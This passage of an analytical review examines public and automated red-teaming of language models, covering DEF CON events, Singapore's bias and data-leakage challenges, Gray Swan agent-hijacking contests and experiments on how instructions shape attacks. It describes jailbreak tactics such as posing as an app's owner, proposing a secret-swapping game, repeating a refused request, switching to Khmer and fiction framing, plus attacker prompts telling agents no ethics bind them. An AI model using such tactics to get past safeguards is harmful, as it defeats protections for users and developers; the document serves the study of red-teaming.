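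The organisers released the conversations and a written analysis. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of that analysis. The most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority on a subject. The analysts concluded that innocent users, who often volunteer their opinions and personal details, may lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who were trying to make the models fail. The released data also don't show which company's model produced which answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied complete systems with extra filters, so the overall success rate doesn't describe any particular product.

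### DEF CON 32: reports instead of single failures

The AI Village wanted the next year's event to produce more than isolated bad answers. Its announcement, *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, invited participants to learn how professionals test and report on language models. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a safety filter called WildGuard.

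*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. Over two days in August 2024, 495 participants prepared 200 "flaw reports". In each report, they had to argue, with evidence, that the system behaved in ways its documentation ruled out. The organisers had written lofty documentation so that participants would have plenty to contradict. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research body, judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation.

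The panel sent most reports back at the first check. Typically, a participant had found one prompt that got past the filter in a familiar way. Because the system's answers vary, one such success may be chance, and the panel wanted evidence of a general failure.

Participants found this frustrating, so on the first day the panel introduced bounties of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, which are attacks that conceal harmful intent to get past safeguards, and the panel received very many of them. It stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of that day.

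One security engineer's attacks followed these changes closely. He began with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel refused them, then earned some $50 bounties and was annoyed again when those stopped. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations that won him two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early small payments. He is only one participant, and he got personal coaching as well as money, but his case shows how a change in scoring can alter what one person submits within two days. The new rules also required depth, since a systematic report takes many prompts about one flaw. Nobody measured whether his attacks became more or less varied.

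Most reports were about getting past the safety filter to obtain harmful output, although the documentation made many other claims that participants could have tested. McGregor and colleagues say they could judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. They expect a broader public to send in more varied reports, some of which would need specialist judges. An organiser who recruits affected users would therefore need more expertise among the judges.

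The event's records are unusually complete because the software logged every prompt and reply. Participants could not hide the cases in which OLMo behaved well, and spot checks caught several reports whose claims didn't match the data. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains all the requests participants sent to the model.

### Singapore, 2024: experts, then an online crowd

The event closest to affected-user red-teaming focused on cultural bias in Asia. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it with Humane Intelligence and institutes in nine countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers both rounds. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part in Singapore in November 2024, and 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

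The targets were four language models: Claude 3.5, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asian languages. Each country's experts tested three of them under codenames, once in English and once in a regional language such as Thai or Hindi.

The experts helped decide what counted as bias. Before the event, IMDA asked each of them for at least ten examples from their own country, drawing on professional knowledge and lived experience, and had them vote on priorities. The Indian group added caste, and the Vietnamese group raised age bias that favours older people over younger ones. The final list had four shared categories (gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, and socio-economic status) and a fifth for biases particular to one country.

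IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. In its guide, it rejected, for example, a request for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable. It approved a question from someone who thinks a new co-worker may soon be pregnant, doubts that the company should keep her, and wants advice on raising this with the boss. Recognizing the bias in some of the results required knowledge of local stereotypes. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, without naming them. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes.

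Acceptance rates were nearly equal in person and online. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the experts flagged as biased in person (60.4%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 that participants flagged online (60.8%).

The acceptance rate does not show that the online crowd was as skilled as the experts. It is the share of flagged answers that an annotator also considered harmful, so it measures how far testers and annotators agreed. It does not measure how many questions a tester had to ask before finding something to flag. A cautious tester who flags one blatant case gets 100%, while a tester who finds thirty biased answers and also flags twenty doubtful ones gets 60%.

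The conditions also differed. The experts competed in national teams for half a day, after workshops on the subject. Online participants could log in whenever they liked over twelve days and could also test in Tamil. The experts averaged about 25 accepted answers each and the online participants about six, but these averages can't be used to compare skill without knowing how long people spent online. (IMDA gives about 30 per expert, which fits if nine of the 54 worked as annotators.) It is also unclear how many online participants had relevant expertise.

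Two groups with the same overall acceptance rate could have performed quite differently in each language, because the overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. In person, annotators accepted 49.2% of flagged answers in English and 67.2% in regional languages. A group with those rates would have an overall rate of 56% if it submitted 40% of its answers in regional languages, and 64% if it submitted 80%.

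**English and regional languages.** IMDA takes the higher acceptance rate in regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker in those languages, but warns that other factors may contribute. One is who judged the answers. Staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers from all nine countries, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in its own language. The local annotators may have seen more bias, just as members of a targeted group saw more hate speech than outsiders did in STAR.

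The category for country-specific biases fits this explanation, since it had the highest acceptance rate of the five in regional languages (77.3%) and the lowest in English (44.3%). But weaker safeguards could produce the same pattern, and the samples are small (119 and 79 flagged answers). Having the same bilingual people judge both sets would help separate the two causes.

Of the successful in-person attacks, 86.1% needed only one message. IMDA takes this as evidence that bias is easy to bring out, but the scoring also gave the experts a reason to keep their attacks short. A success earned three points if it took one message, two if it took two, one if it took three, and nothing if it took more. With three messages, a participant could earn nine points from three separate successes or one point from a single conversation. IMDA chose this rule because it wanted short examples for automated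 tests.

The 86.1% therefore shows that one message is enough to elicit many biases, but not that longer conversations are less productive. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that longer conversations succeeded more often in a contest to extract secrets from protected chatbots. Slow forms of harm, such as a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a user's prejudice, would hardly appear in Singapore's data.

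The organisers tried to discourage repetition with bonus points. A team got 5 for successes in four of the five categories, 5 for every five successes within one category, and 10 for every ten unique successes.

Suppose a team has ten unique one-message successes, worth 30 points plus 10 for uniqueness. If all ten are about gender, it gets another 10 for depth and totals 50. If it has two in each category, it gets 5 for breadth and nothing for depth, and totals 45. So a team with few successes did better by concentrating on one category. With 25 successes, an even spread would score higher, because it would earn every depth bonus as well as the one for breadth. But the nine teams averaged nearly 150 accepted answers each, so 5 points for breadth had little effect on their scores. Most of a team's score came from volume, with a moderate reward for avoiding repeats.

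**Taught strategies.** Few of the experts knew how to test a language model, so IMDA taught them using a guide. It offered workplace and family scenarios and fill-in-the-blank templates, such as a job reference in which the tester changes only the candidate's gender. It also suggested tactics such as appealing to tradition and giving the model false premises to accept. All the experts had the same guide, so the results can't show whether it widened or narrowed the range of attacks they tried.

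These tips also weaken IMDA's conclusion that bias is not uncommon in everyday use. Some successful prompts made the model choose, without explanation, which of three regions has the prettiest people, and IMDA notes that models forced to choose may simply pick the first option. The exercise shows that fairly ordinary questions can bring out bias, but measuring how often ordinary users encounter it would require a sample of real conversations.

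Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and acceptance rates varied greatly between countries. In one disputed case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as a lack of regional inclusiveness, but IMDA thought the answer might be sensible because many people there look for a partner from their own region.

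### Secrets, agents and counts of every attempt

IMDA kept the multilingual format for a second challenge in 2026 but changed the subject from bias to data leakage. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), which gives first observations from the event, reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps. The points for each of the seven tasks depended on how often participants solved it. Prizes went to the best three individuals in English and to the best participants from each country in their regional language.

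Success was much easier to judge than in 2024, because a participant either obtained the secret or didn't. Simple techniques, such as claiming to be the owner or proposing a game in which each side reveals a secret, worked against weakly protected apps. One app refused a request, then complied when exactly the same request was repeated. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the secret in English, but only one plain question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA suggests that the model had less training data in Khmer and failed to recognise that different phrases referred to the same secret. If the participant tried English first, the hour of practice may also have helped.

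Knowledge of languages clearly still mattered in 2026, but knowledge of local prejudice did not, because the organisers had defined the harm in advance as the release of a particular string of text. Insults and stereotypes, the harms that affected people are supposed to recognise best, are hard to score this clearly.

Other security contests have published counts of every attempt. In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 anonymous models acting as agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) to try to elicit 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. In another Gray Swan competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that they found at least one successful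 attack against each of 13 leading models.

| Event | What the organisers counted | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31 | Conversations | 17,469 | 2,702 | 15% |
| DEF CON 31 | Submissions | 6,384 | 2,702 | 42% |
| Singapore 2024, in person | Flagged answers | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Singapore 2024, online | Flagged answers | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Attempts | 1,800,000 | 62,000 | 3% |

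In the table's last column, the success rate for cultural experts in Singapore is nearly twenty times the rate for people competing for large cash prizes, but most of the difference could come from how results were counted. The Singapore figures leave out every question that produced nothing worth flagging, while Gray Swan's include every failure. The models, harms and judges also differed. A fair comparison of testers would also need a record of the attempts they abandoned.

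Even complete logs would cover only the people who took part, and they are not a representative sample of a model's users. The roughly 2,500 people who queued before the doors opened at DEF CON 31 had chosen to travel to a hacker conference. In Singapore, partner institutes helped select the experts. Cash prizes attract people who expect to win. A harm that nobody reported may therefore be rare, or it may affect people who were not there. Stay-at-home parents and night-shift workers, for example, are unlikely to be well represented at a convention.

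Participants at DEF CON 31 averaged about eight conversations each, spread over very different tasks, which is little data for estimating how varied each person's attacks were. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a smaller exercise at Sapienza University of Rome that collected 1,364 conversations from 48 master's students in two-hour sessions, or about 28 each. The organisers assigned groups of students to attack data, the model or infrastructure, and afterwards labelled the techniques in every conversation. Data like these could show how varied each student's attacks were, although the organisers had refined their list of techniques using the same attacks, so the list was bound to fit them well.

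### What participants get in return

Developers get many attacks from these events at little cost, but the benefit to participants is less obvious. Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, examined this benefit in their 26 interviews and at three events: DEF CON 31; a January 2024 session where election officials and other experts tested five models' answers about voting; and a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The Tulsa event combined red-teaming with practical uses of AI in Black communities, such as planning a business launch.

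Their main criticism is that the public can test systems that companies have already built, but not help shape systems still in development. Participants also seldom learn what happened to their findings. One hired tester recalled that the developers had said they might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters, and that changes to the content policy also seemed possible, but he never found out whether either happened. A community college student who took part at DEF CON 31 liked the idea of shifting power towards communities, but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data" while pretending to listen.

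Lack of goodwill is only part of the explanation. Interviewees pointed out that a language model can't be patched like ordinary software, and that fully retraining one costs millions of dollars. One developer said that the people who know how to reduce a harm often work far from those who control how customers use the model. These difficulties may excuse a slow fix, but they don't explain why a company can't tell testers what it did with their reports.

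Some interviewees saw less need for public influence. A government specialist who had helped to organise a public event argued that people don't care about the details of AI design and just want protection. Others valued the events mainly as education. One student said that many of her peers planned to start their own AI projects at college afterwards, and a security practitioner thought that people learn not to trust a chatbot too much when they can make it say anything. Events can have these benefits even if no developer reads the participants' attacks, but in that case organisers shouldn't present them as a way for the public to govern AI.

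The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Singh and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own networks and referrals from earlier interviewees. They had also been community partners in the DEF CON 31 event, which gave them good access but also a stake in the subject.

DEF CON 32 is the best counterexample to their criticism, because participants there brought about a change during the event. A policy researcher with experience testing neural networks noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as endorsing the model for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel then rewrote the documentation to exclude legal advice. It also paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund, and McGregor and colleagues published all the changes to the documentation.

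This is real influence, but it is limited because the panel changed only a description of the model. OLMo could still give bad legal advice to anyone who hadn't read the description. McGregor and colleagues expect the reports to improve later versions and argue that the new wording makes harm by responsible users much less likely. This argument seems optimistic, since the cases they hope to prevent involve lawyers who submitted invented citations without checking them. The money was also unevenly shared. It averaged about $15 per participant, but the security engineer won $2,350, nearly a third of the total.

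The conditions were also unusually favourable. OLMo's developer is exceptionally open, and its staff sat in the same room as the testers for two days and helped them improve their reports. To persuade the panel, participants had to build a technical argument from many examples, which suited an engineer and a researcher who had tested neural networks before. A participant in the Tulsa event told Singh and colleagues that most people in the room were near-beginners and needed to learn in much smaller steps.

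Participants in Singapore's event had influence at an earlier stage, when they chose which biases to look for. This required knowledge of their own societies and hardly any knowledge of AI. IMDA planned to turn the results into automated tests, but the developers, not the participants, still decided whether to fix anything.

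## Experiments on instructions and examples

The organisers of public events usually gave everyone the same guide or handout, so we can't tell from their results what effect it had. Researchers can test this by giving the guide to some participants and not others. Psychologists have run many such experiments with people inventing toys, gadgets or software, and computer scientists have recently begun to run them with AI attackers. The psychology experiments show how guidance affects people's ideas, but their tasks are very different from red-teaming. The AI experiments use red-teaming tasks but no human testers, and the largest measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were.

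### Design fixation

In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design everyday objects, such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people. *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack* reproduces another of the briefs, which called for a rack that would fit all bikes and cars without damaging either. Half of the participants first saw a picture of an example design, and the other half saw only the written problem. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that, in all four design problems, people who had seen the example included its features in their own designs unusually often.

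In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) found that participants copied unsuitable features of the examples, even when explicitly told not to use them. Participants also copied omissions. Those who had seen an example measuring cup with no overflow device tended to leave one out too.

Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, in which designers limit what they come up with by sticking to a set of ideas. The copied omissions may matter most for red-teaming. If every example in a handout is a single message, testers may never think of attacking through a long conversation.

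Some later attempts to replicate this effect largely failed, and the apparent fixation seemed to depend on how familiar the designers already were with existing products.

### Conformity to examples

Jansson and Smith's participants had a practical problem that the example solved, so they may have copied it only because they couldn't think of another solution. Smith and colleagues therefore chose a task with no right answer. They asked 94 psychology students to spend 20 minutes drawing new toys and another 20 drawing creatures from an imaginary planet. About half of the students first had 90 seconds to look at three examples. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous exercise.

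Students who had seen the examples gave 37% of their creatures a tail, compared with 15% for students who had not. Averaged over the three features, the rate for creatures was 24% with examples and 11% without, and the rate for toys was 35% with examples and 22% without. These differences are about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Both groups drew about three creatures and three toys each, so the examples did not change how much students drew.

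The second experiment, with 91 students, tested whether the effect wears off. The average rate was 42% when students drew creatures straight after seeing the examples and 26% when they drew them 23 minutes later. But the rate also fell among students who had seen no examples, from 19% on the first task to 10% on the second, and the gap between the groups did not shrink significantly.

The third experiment tested whether students copied because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In it, 80 students in four groups of 20 drew creatures.

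| What the students saw and heard | Average rate of the examples' features |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, and a request for ideas as different as possible | 33% |
| Examples, and a request for ideas like them | 44% |

The students in the third row of the table had also heard that examples restrict people's creativity. They still used the examples' features about twice as often as students who had seen no examples. Smith and colleagues concluded that the conformity was unintentional, because students who were trying to copy would have stopped when asked to differ. With only 20 students in each group, the difference between the first two rows was not quite significant in this experiment, but it was significant in the other two.

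The third row is discouraging for organisers. In 2022, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers some example topics and then urged them to make up their own. If examples influence the attacks people write in the same way as the imaginary creatures they invent, that encouragement doesn't undo the effect of the examples.

The scores count three chosen features and don't measure overall variety, so a student could copy the tail and vary everything else. But because everyone in the examples group had seen the same three creatures, copying made different people's drawings more alike. The experiments are therefore more direct evidence about the diversity of a group's pooled ideas than about the variety of one person's ideas.

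People can also pick up a theme without copying specific features. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed participants examples whose shared features all related to hostility. The participants' own creations then contained hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. A researcher who looks only for literal copying would miss this effect. In red-teaming, a handout full of insults might lead testers to invent new insults and neglect less obvious harms, such as bad medical advice.

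### When examples help

Examples also have benefits. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. Solutions that copied more from the examples also tended to be higher quality. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example helped most.

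Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote part of a problem in depth instead of moving between different parts. That would explain how novelty can rise while variety falls, since novelty depends on how rare an idea is and variety depends on how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. If forty testers all see the same obscure attack and each develops a version of it, they may produce attacks that testers who hadn't seen it would never have tried, but all forty would be versions of one idea.

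Showing each tester a different unusual example might make their attacks more novel without reducing the variety of attacks across the group. This is an inference from design research and would need testing with red-teamers.

Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed two types of example to explain why some restrict people's ideas and others stimulate them. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, found a benefit from showing examples early and often. So organisers need to consider which examples to give, how many, and whether everybody should get the same ones, more than whether to give examples at all.

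The evidence for creativity courses in general is less certain. In a later meta-analysis of creativity training, Sio and co-authors warned that earlier reviews had overlooked the quality of the studies and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and not failures. Both oversights could make training look more effective than it is.

### Requirements or ideas

A single word in the instructions can affect originality. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) gave 42 people a list of things that a piece of software might do and asked them for design concepts. They randomly assigned participants to receive the list labelled as either "requirements" or "ideas". Judges rated the "requirements" group's designs as significantly less original (Mann-Whitney U = 116.5, p = 0.004).

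The U statistic comes from comparing every member of one group with every member of the other. If each group had 21 people, there were 441 such pairs. Counting ties as half, the person with "requirements" had the more original design in 116.5 pairs (about 26%) and the person with "ideas" in the other 74%, which is a large effect for a difference of one word.

*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2021) reports two randomised experiments, with 42 and 34 participants, that also included a list of prioritised requirements. Both kinds of requirement made designs less original on average but more practical. These experiments don't show how the wording has its effect, so Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) then studied 21 pairs of designers at work, in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*.

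Red-teaming instructions vary in the same way. An organiser can assign a tester one rule to make the chatbot break, as Google DeepMind did in STAR, or suggest a few topics. If the result carries over, assigned tasks would produce more of the attacks the organiser wanted and fewer that nobody had expected. That might be a good trade-off when the organiser already knows which harms to look for, but it is a poor one when the organiser invites affected users to discover harms missing from the list.

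### What red-teaming instructions contain

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines the question in red-teaming itself. It reviews 228 instances of red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated, and identifies thirteen dimensions on which their instructions differ. Michael Feffer also led the 2024 review of six publicised exercises.

| Dimension | Range in practice | Treatment in the later simulation |
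|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any bad behaviour, or one field such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short gloss, or a detailed list with criteria | Measured |
| Expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence | Fixed |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct access to an AI agent | Several targets, one kind of access |
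| Conduct | Forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethics | Taken from the original instructions |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack | Fixed |
| Format | Free-form reports or set templates | Fixed |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks | Fixed |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each in their own time | Fixed |
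| Incentives | Pay, prizes, or appeals to help AI safety | Not applicable |

Instructions for human red-teamers usually include a goal, sometimes with suggested strategies, and often a list of prohibited actions. Instructions for AI agents usually assign a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often include an assurance that no law or ethical standard binds the agent. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people need limits to take part responsibly, while an agent may need permission because its safety training would otherwise stop it from attacking. Many organisers publish their instructions in full, but some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

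### Forty-five versions of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which the instructions varied and the attacker stayed the same. They started with five real sets of instructions, all written for people:

- Anthropic's instructions to its 2022 crowd;
- Meta's, for getting a chatbot to use offensive language;
- those from a study of stereotypes at KAIST, a South Korean university;
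- Gray Swan's, for cybersecurity professionals;
- the UK AI Security Institute's, for a contest to break AI agents.

The language model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each of these five templates to ask for different harms while keeping the template's structure. The harms came from three domains (autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm), each with three levels of specificity, which gave 45 versions in total. For physical harm, the low level named only the domain, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added instructions for making a particular poison.

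The same language model, in the role of the tester, then wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions. None of these attacks worked in their original form, so a program called PAIR refined them repeatedly. Feffer and colleagues used the attacks on five target models whose weights anyone can download. This gave 22,500 attacks (45 × 100 × 5), of which 20,812 remained after they removed cases where a model had failed to respond properly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

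| Instructions | All attacks | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 18.3% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Medium specificity | 16.1% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| High specificity | 17.3% | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| With examples | 21.7% | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% |
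| Without definitions | 18.7% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| Short | 18.0% | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% |
| Medium length | 14.9% | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Long | 19.2% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% |

The first column suggests giving examples, leaving out definitions and avoiding medium-length instructions, but the other columns do not consistently support these rules. Examples nearly doubled success for autonomy and physical harm but hardly affected it for psychological harm. Definitions were associated with much lower success for psychological harm and made almost no difference for physical harm. For physical harm, success was higher with longer instructions.

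The results for specificity are the hardest to interpret. In the first column, success fell at the medium level and partly recovered at the high level, but only psychological harm shows that recovery, and success in the other two domains fell at each step. Feffer and colleagues attribute the fall for physical harm to refusals, since a well-guarded model is more likely to detect a request about a specific, severe danger. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, success for physical harm fell from 13.9% at the low level to 5.1% at the medium level and 5.3% at the high level. The drop came at the medium level, where the instructions did not yet name a poison. On another target, Mistral-Small, success rose from 11.5% to 15.7% over the same three levels.

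The simulation also used only one sequence of target harms, from general to specific, in each domain. For autonomy harm, the medium level was loss of copyright and the high level was a request for a long passage from a particular novel. The move from low to medium therefore also changed the subject, from control over one's own decisions to intellectual property. A different subdomain might have produced a different curve, so the simulation is better evidence that the choice of target harm matters than it is of the effect of specificity.

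### How much the instructions mattered

Attacks that share a template or a target model tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 20,812 attacks as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Feffer and colleagues therefore used a mixed model. This is a regression that gives each template, harm domain and target model its own baseline chance of success and estimates how much specificity, length, examples and definitions raise or lower that chance.

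In this model, all four properties had statistically significant effects. Length had the strongest effect and definitions the weakest (p = 0.042). Short instructions did better than long ones after the adjustment, although long ones did better in the table's raw figures.

The model also estimates how much the baselines differ. A typical difference (one standard deviation) between harm domains multiplied the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by 1.24. A typical difference between target models multiplied them by 1.31. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, the first would raise the chance to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

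Feffer and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. They sensibly point out that an exercise may find few harms of some kind partly because of its instructions, and not only because the model is safe. Organisers should therefore publish their instructions, or at least describe them, along with their success rates.

The comparison between 1.24 and 1.31 is fairly weak because the five targets were all open-weight models with fairly similar success rates. When Feffer and colleagues added an unnamed frontier model with much stronger defences, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of success by about 5.7. Across a wider range of products, then, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harm. Together, the four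 instruction properties explained only about 6% of the variation in success, and adding the baselines raised this to about 10%.

### Only five templates

Feffer and colleagues assigned the harms and the levels of specificity, but not the examples or definitions, which came with the templates. Only the Anthropic and UK templates had examples, and only the Meta and UK templates had definitions. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing two documents with three others.

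Those documents differ in many other ways. Gray Swan's template, which has no examples, told professionals how to probe a computer system without deleting data or crashing it, which is an odd starting point for attacks on a chatbot. When the subject was self-harm, one attack based on this template cast the chatbot as a forum moderator searching for distressed members, while one based on Anthropic's document cast it as a therapist talking to a client. If attacks based on Gray Swan's template succeed less often, the cause may be these other differences rather than the missing examples.

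The KAIST template includes an instruction for testers to consult strategy cards when they get stuck, but the simulated instructions contain only a placeholder where the cards would be. The AI attacker was therefore told that hints existed but, unlike the human participants, could not read them. For this reason, the template's results are not evidence about people who had the cards.

Replications on stronger models gave mixed support. In one, a frontier model wrote both the instructions and the attacks. When the regression included a baseline for each template, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a significant effect. Feffer and colleagues then removed the baseline because it overlaps with two properties that never vary within a template, and both effects became highly significant. But without the baseline, the regression attributes differences between templates to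 examples and definitions, even though those differences could have other causes. Generating thousands more attacks from the same five templates would not solve this problem.

In the other replication, the frontier model was the target. Length, the strongest predictor in the main analysis, no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.328), while the effects of specificity and examples were only just significant.

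The findings on examples and definitions are best treated as hypotheses. A direct test would add or remove the examples in one template and change nothing else.

### Attackers rewarded only for success

Tava measured how varied the attacks were, which the simulation hadn't done, in the experiment with an AI attacker rewarded only for success. The experiment was meant to reproduce a loss of diversity that *Learning to Attack and Defend* had reported. The attacker and a defending model trained against each other for twelve rounds, with two updates to the attacker in each round. Tava ran this process three times.

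After each update, Tava measured the embedding distance between attacks on the same request, averaged it over 26 harmful requests, and compared this average with its value before training. He decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if the average and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 75% of that value and the attacks remained effective.

| Diversity compared with the untrained attacker | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
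|---|---|---|---|
| After round 4 | 108% | 84% | 79% |
| After round 8 | 67% | 77% | 79% |
| After round 12 | 63% | 61% | 63% |

Only the results after round 12 met the criterion. Run 1 narrowly missed it after round 8 because the upper end of its interval was 75.4%. In two of the runs, diversity rose to 141% after one update and 166% after two before it started to fall.

Part of the decline in diversity is due to attacks getting longer. By the end, they were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, with diversity after round 12 at 68% to 72% of the starting level.

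When the successful attacks were sorted automatically by strategy, requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the early updates to 63% in the late ones across the three runs combined. But the runs differed in how varied their strategies were. In run 1, Tava's entropy figures convert to an effective number of strategies between 2.7 and 4.7 for the first 20 updates, and only about 2 for the last four. In run 3, the effective number stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 throughout.

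Yet embedding diversity fell as far in run 3 as in run 1. The attacker in run 3 kept using several strategies, but its attacks on any one request became more alike. A researcher who counted only strategies would have reported no loss of diversity in that run.

Tava's experiment can't show that the reward caused the narrowing, because there was no comparison attacker with a different reward. He also decided to stop training after seeing that diversity had fallen, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. Still, three runs with the same outcome, together with the earlier study, make it likely that attackers trained this way produce less varied attacks over time.

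### From machines to people

The effect of examples is the finding most likely to apply to people, because experiments with people show a similar effect. The AI attacker succeeded more often when given examples, and human designers who copied more tended to produce better solutions. In the design studies, copying also reduced the number of categories people explored, and nothing in the simulation contradicts this.

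Unlike the students who drew creatures, red-teamers get feedback. A tester who copies an example has a reason to try something else if the model refuses, and a reason to repeat the attack if it works. Fixation might therefore be weaker than in the drawing studies when the examples no longer work, and stronger when they still do.

Rewards for success also lead people to repeat themselves to some extent. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned more by working faster, reused one template with small changes, and Singapore's organisers added bonus points to discourage repetition. But people can get bored with a trick that works or curious about one that doesn't, whereas Tava's attacker was rewarded only for success. It also wrote 36,864 attacks during each run. Someone at a public event makes a few dozen at most, and an afternoon of human practice can't be matched to a particular round of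 machine training.

The three attackers in Tava's runs had the same reward and starting model but ended with different mixes of strategies. People who learn only from their own successes may likewise develop different habits, so that each person's attacks become less varied while the group's remain diverse. A shared handout or a public list of winning attacks would reduce the group's diversity by teaching everyone the same habits.

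The result for definitions of harm is much less likely to apply to human testers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal, which would not happen with people because they have no safety training. A definition could affect people in other ways. A teenager who thinks "harmful" means swearing might learn that it also covers encouraging an eating disorder, and try more kinds of attack as a result. Another teenager might know of a harm that the definition leaves out and decide not to report it. The simulation could not detect either effect, because its attacker had no experience of its own to compare with the definition.

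## Two workshop studies of people taught before they probed

Feffer and colleagues meant their simulation to motivate studies with people. Two workshop studies address the question more directly, because affected users had a short lesson and then tested real AI systems. One involved teenagers in the United States, and the other involved South Koreans who face prejudice over which university they attended. Both studies are good evidence of what people try after being taught, but they are small and had no untaught group, so they are much weaker evidence of what the teaching changed.

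### Seventeen teenagers and three everyday systems

*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 15 of them girls, in a city on the US East Coast. The researchers recruited them through community centres and after-school science and technology programmes, so most had some experience of computing. The teenagers came in two groups and earned $10 an hour.

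Their task was to "break" an image generator, Google's image search, and the suggestions in Google's search bar. Breaking a system meant getting it to produce something the teenager considered incorrect or potentially harmful, or disagreed with. This is broader than most red-teaming, since a badly drawn shark would count. Each teenager worked on a laptop and noted inputs and results on a worksheet, while researchers went round asking the teenagers what they expected to happen and why.

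Everyone managed to break something. In 32 worksheet entries a teenager claimed to have succeeded, and the researchers agreed with all 32.

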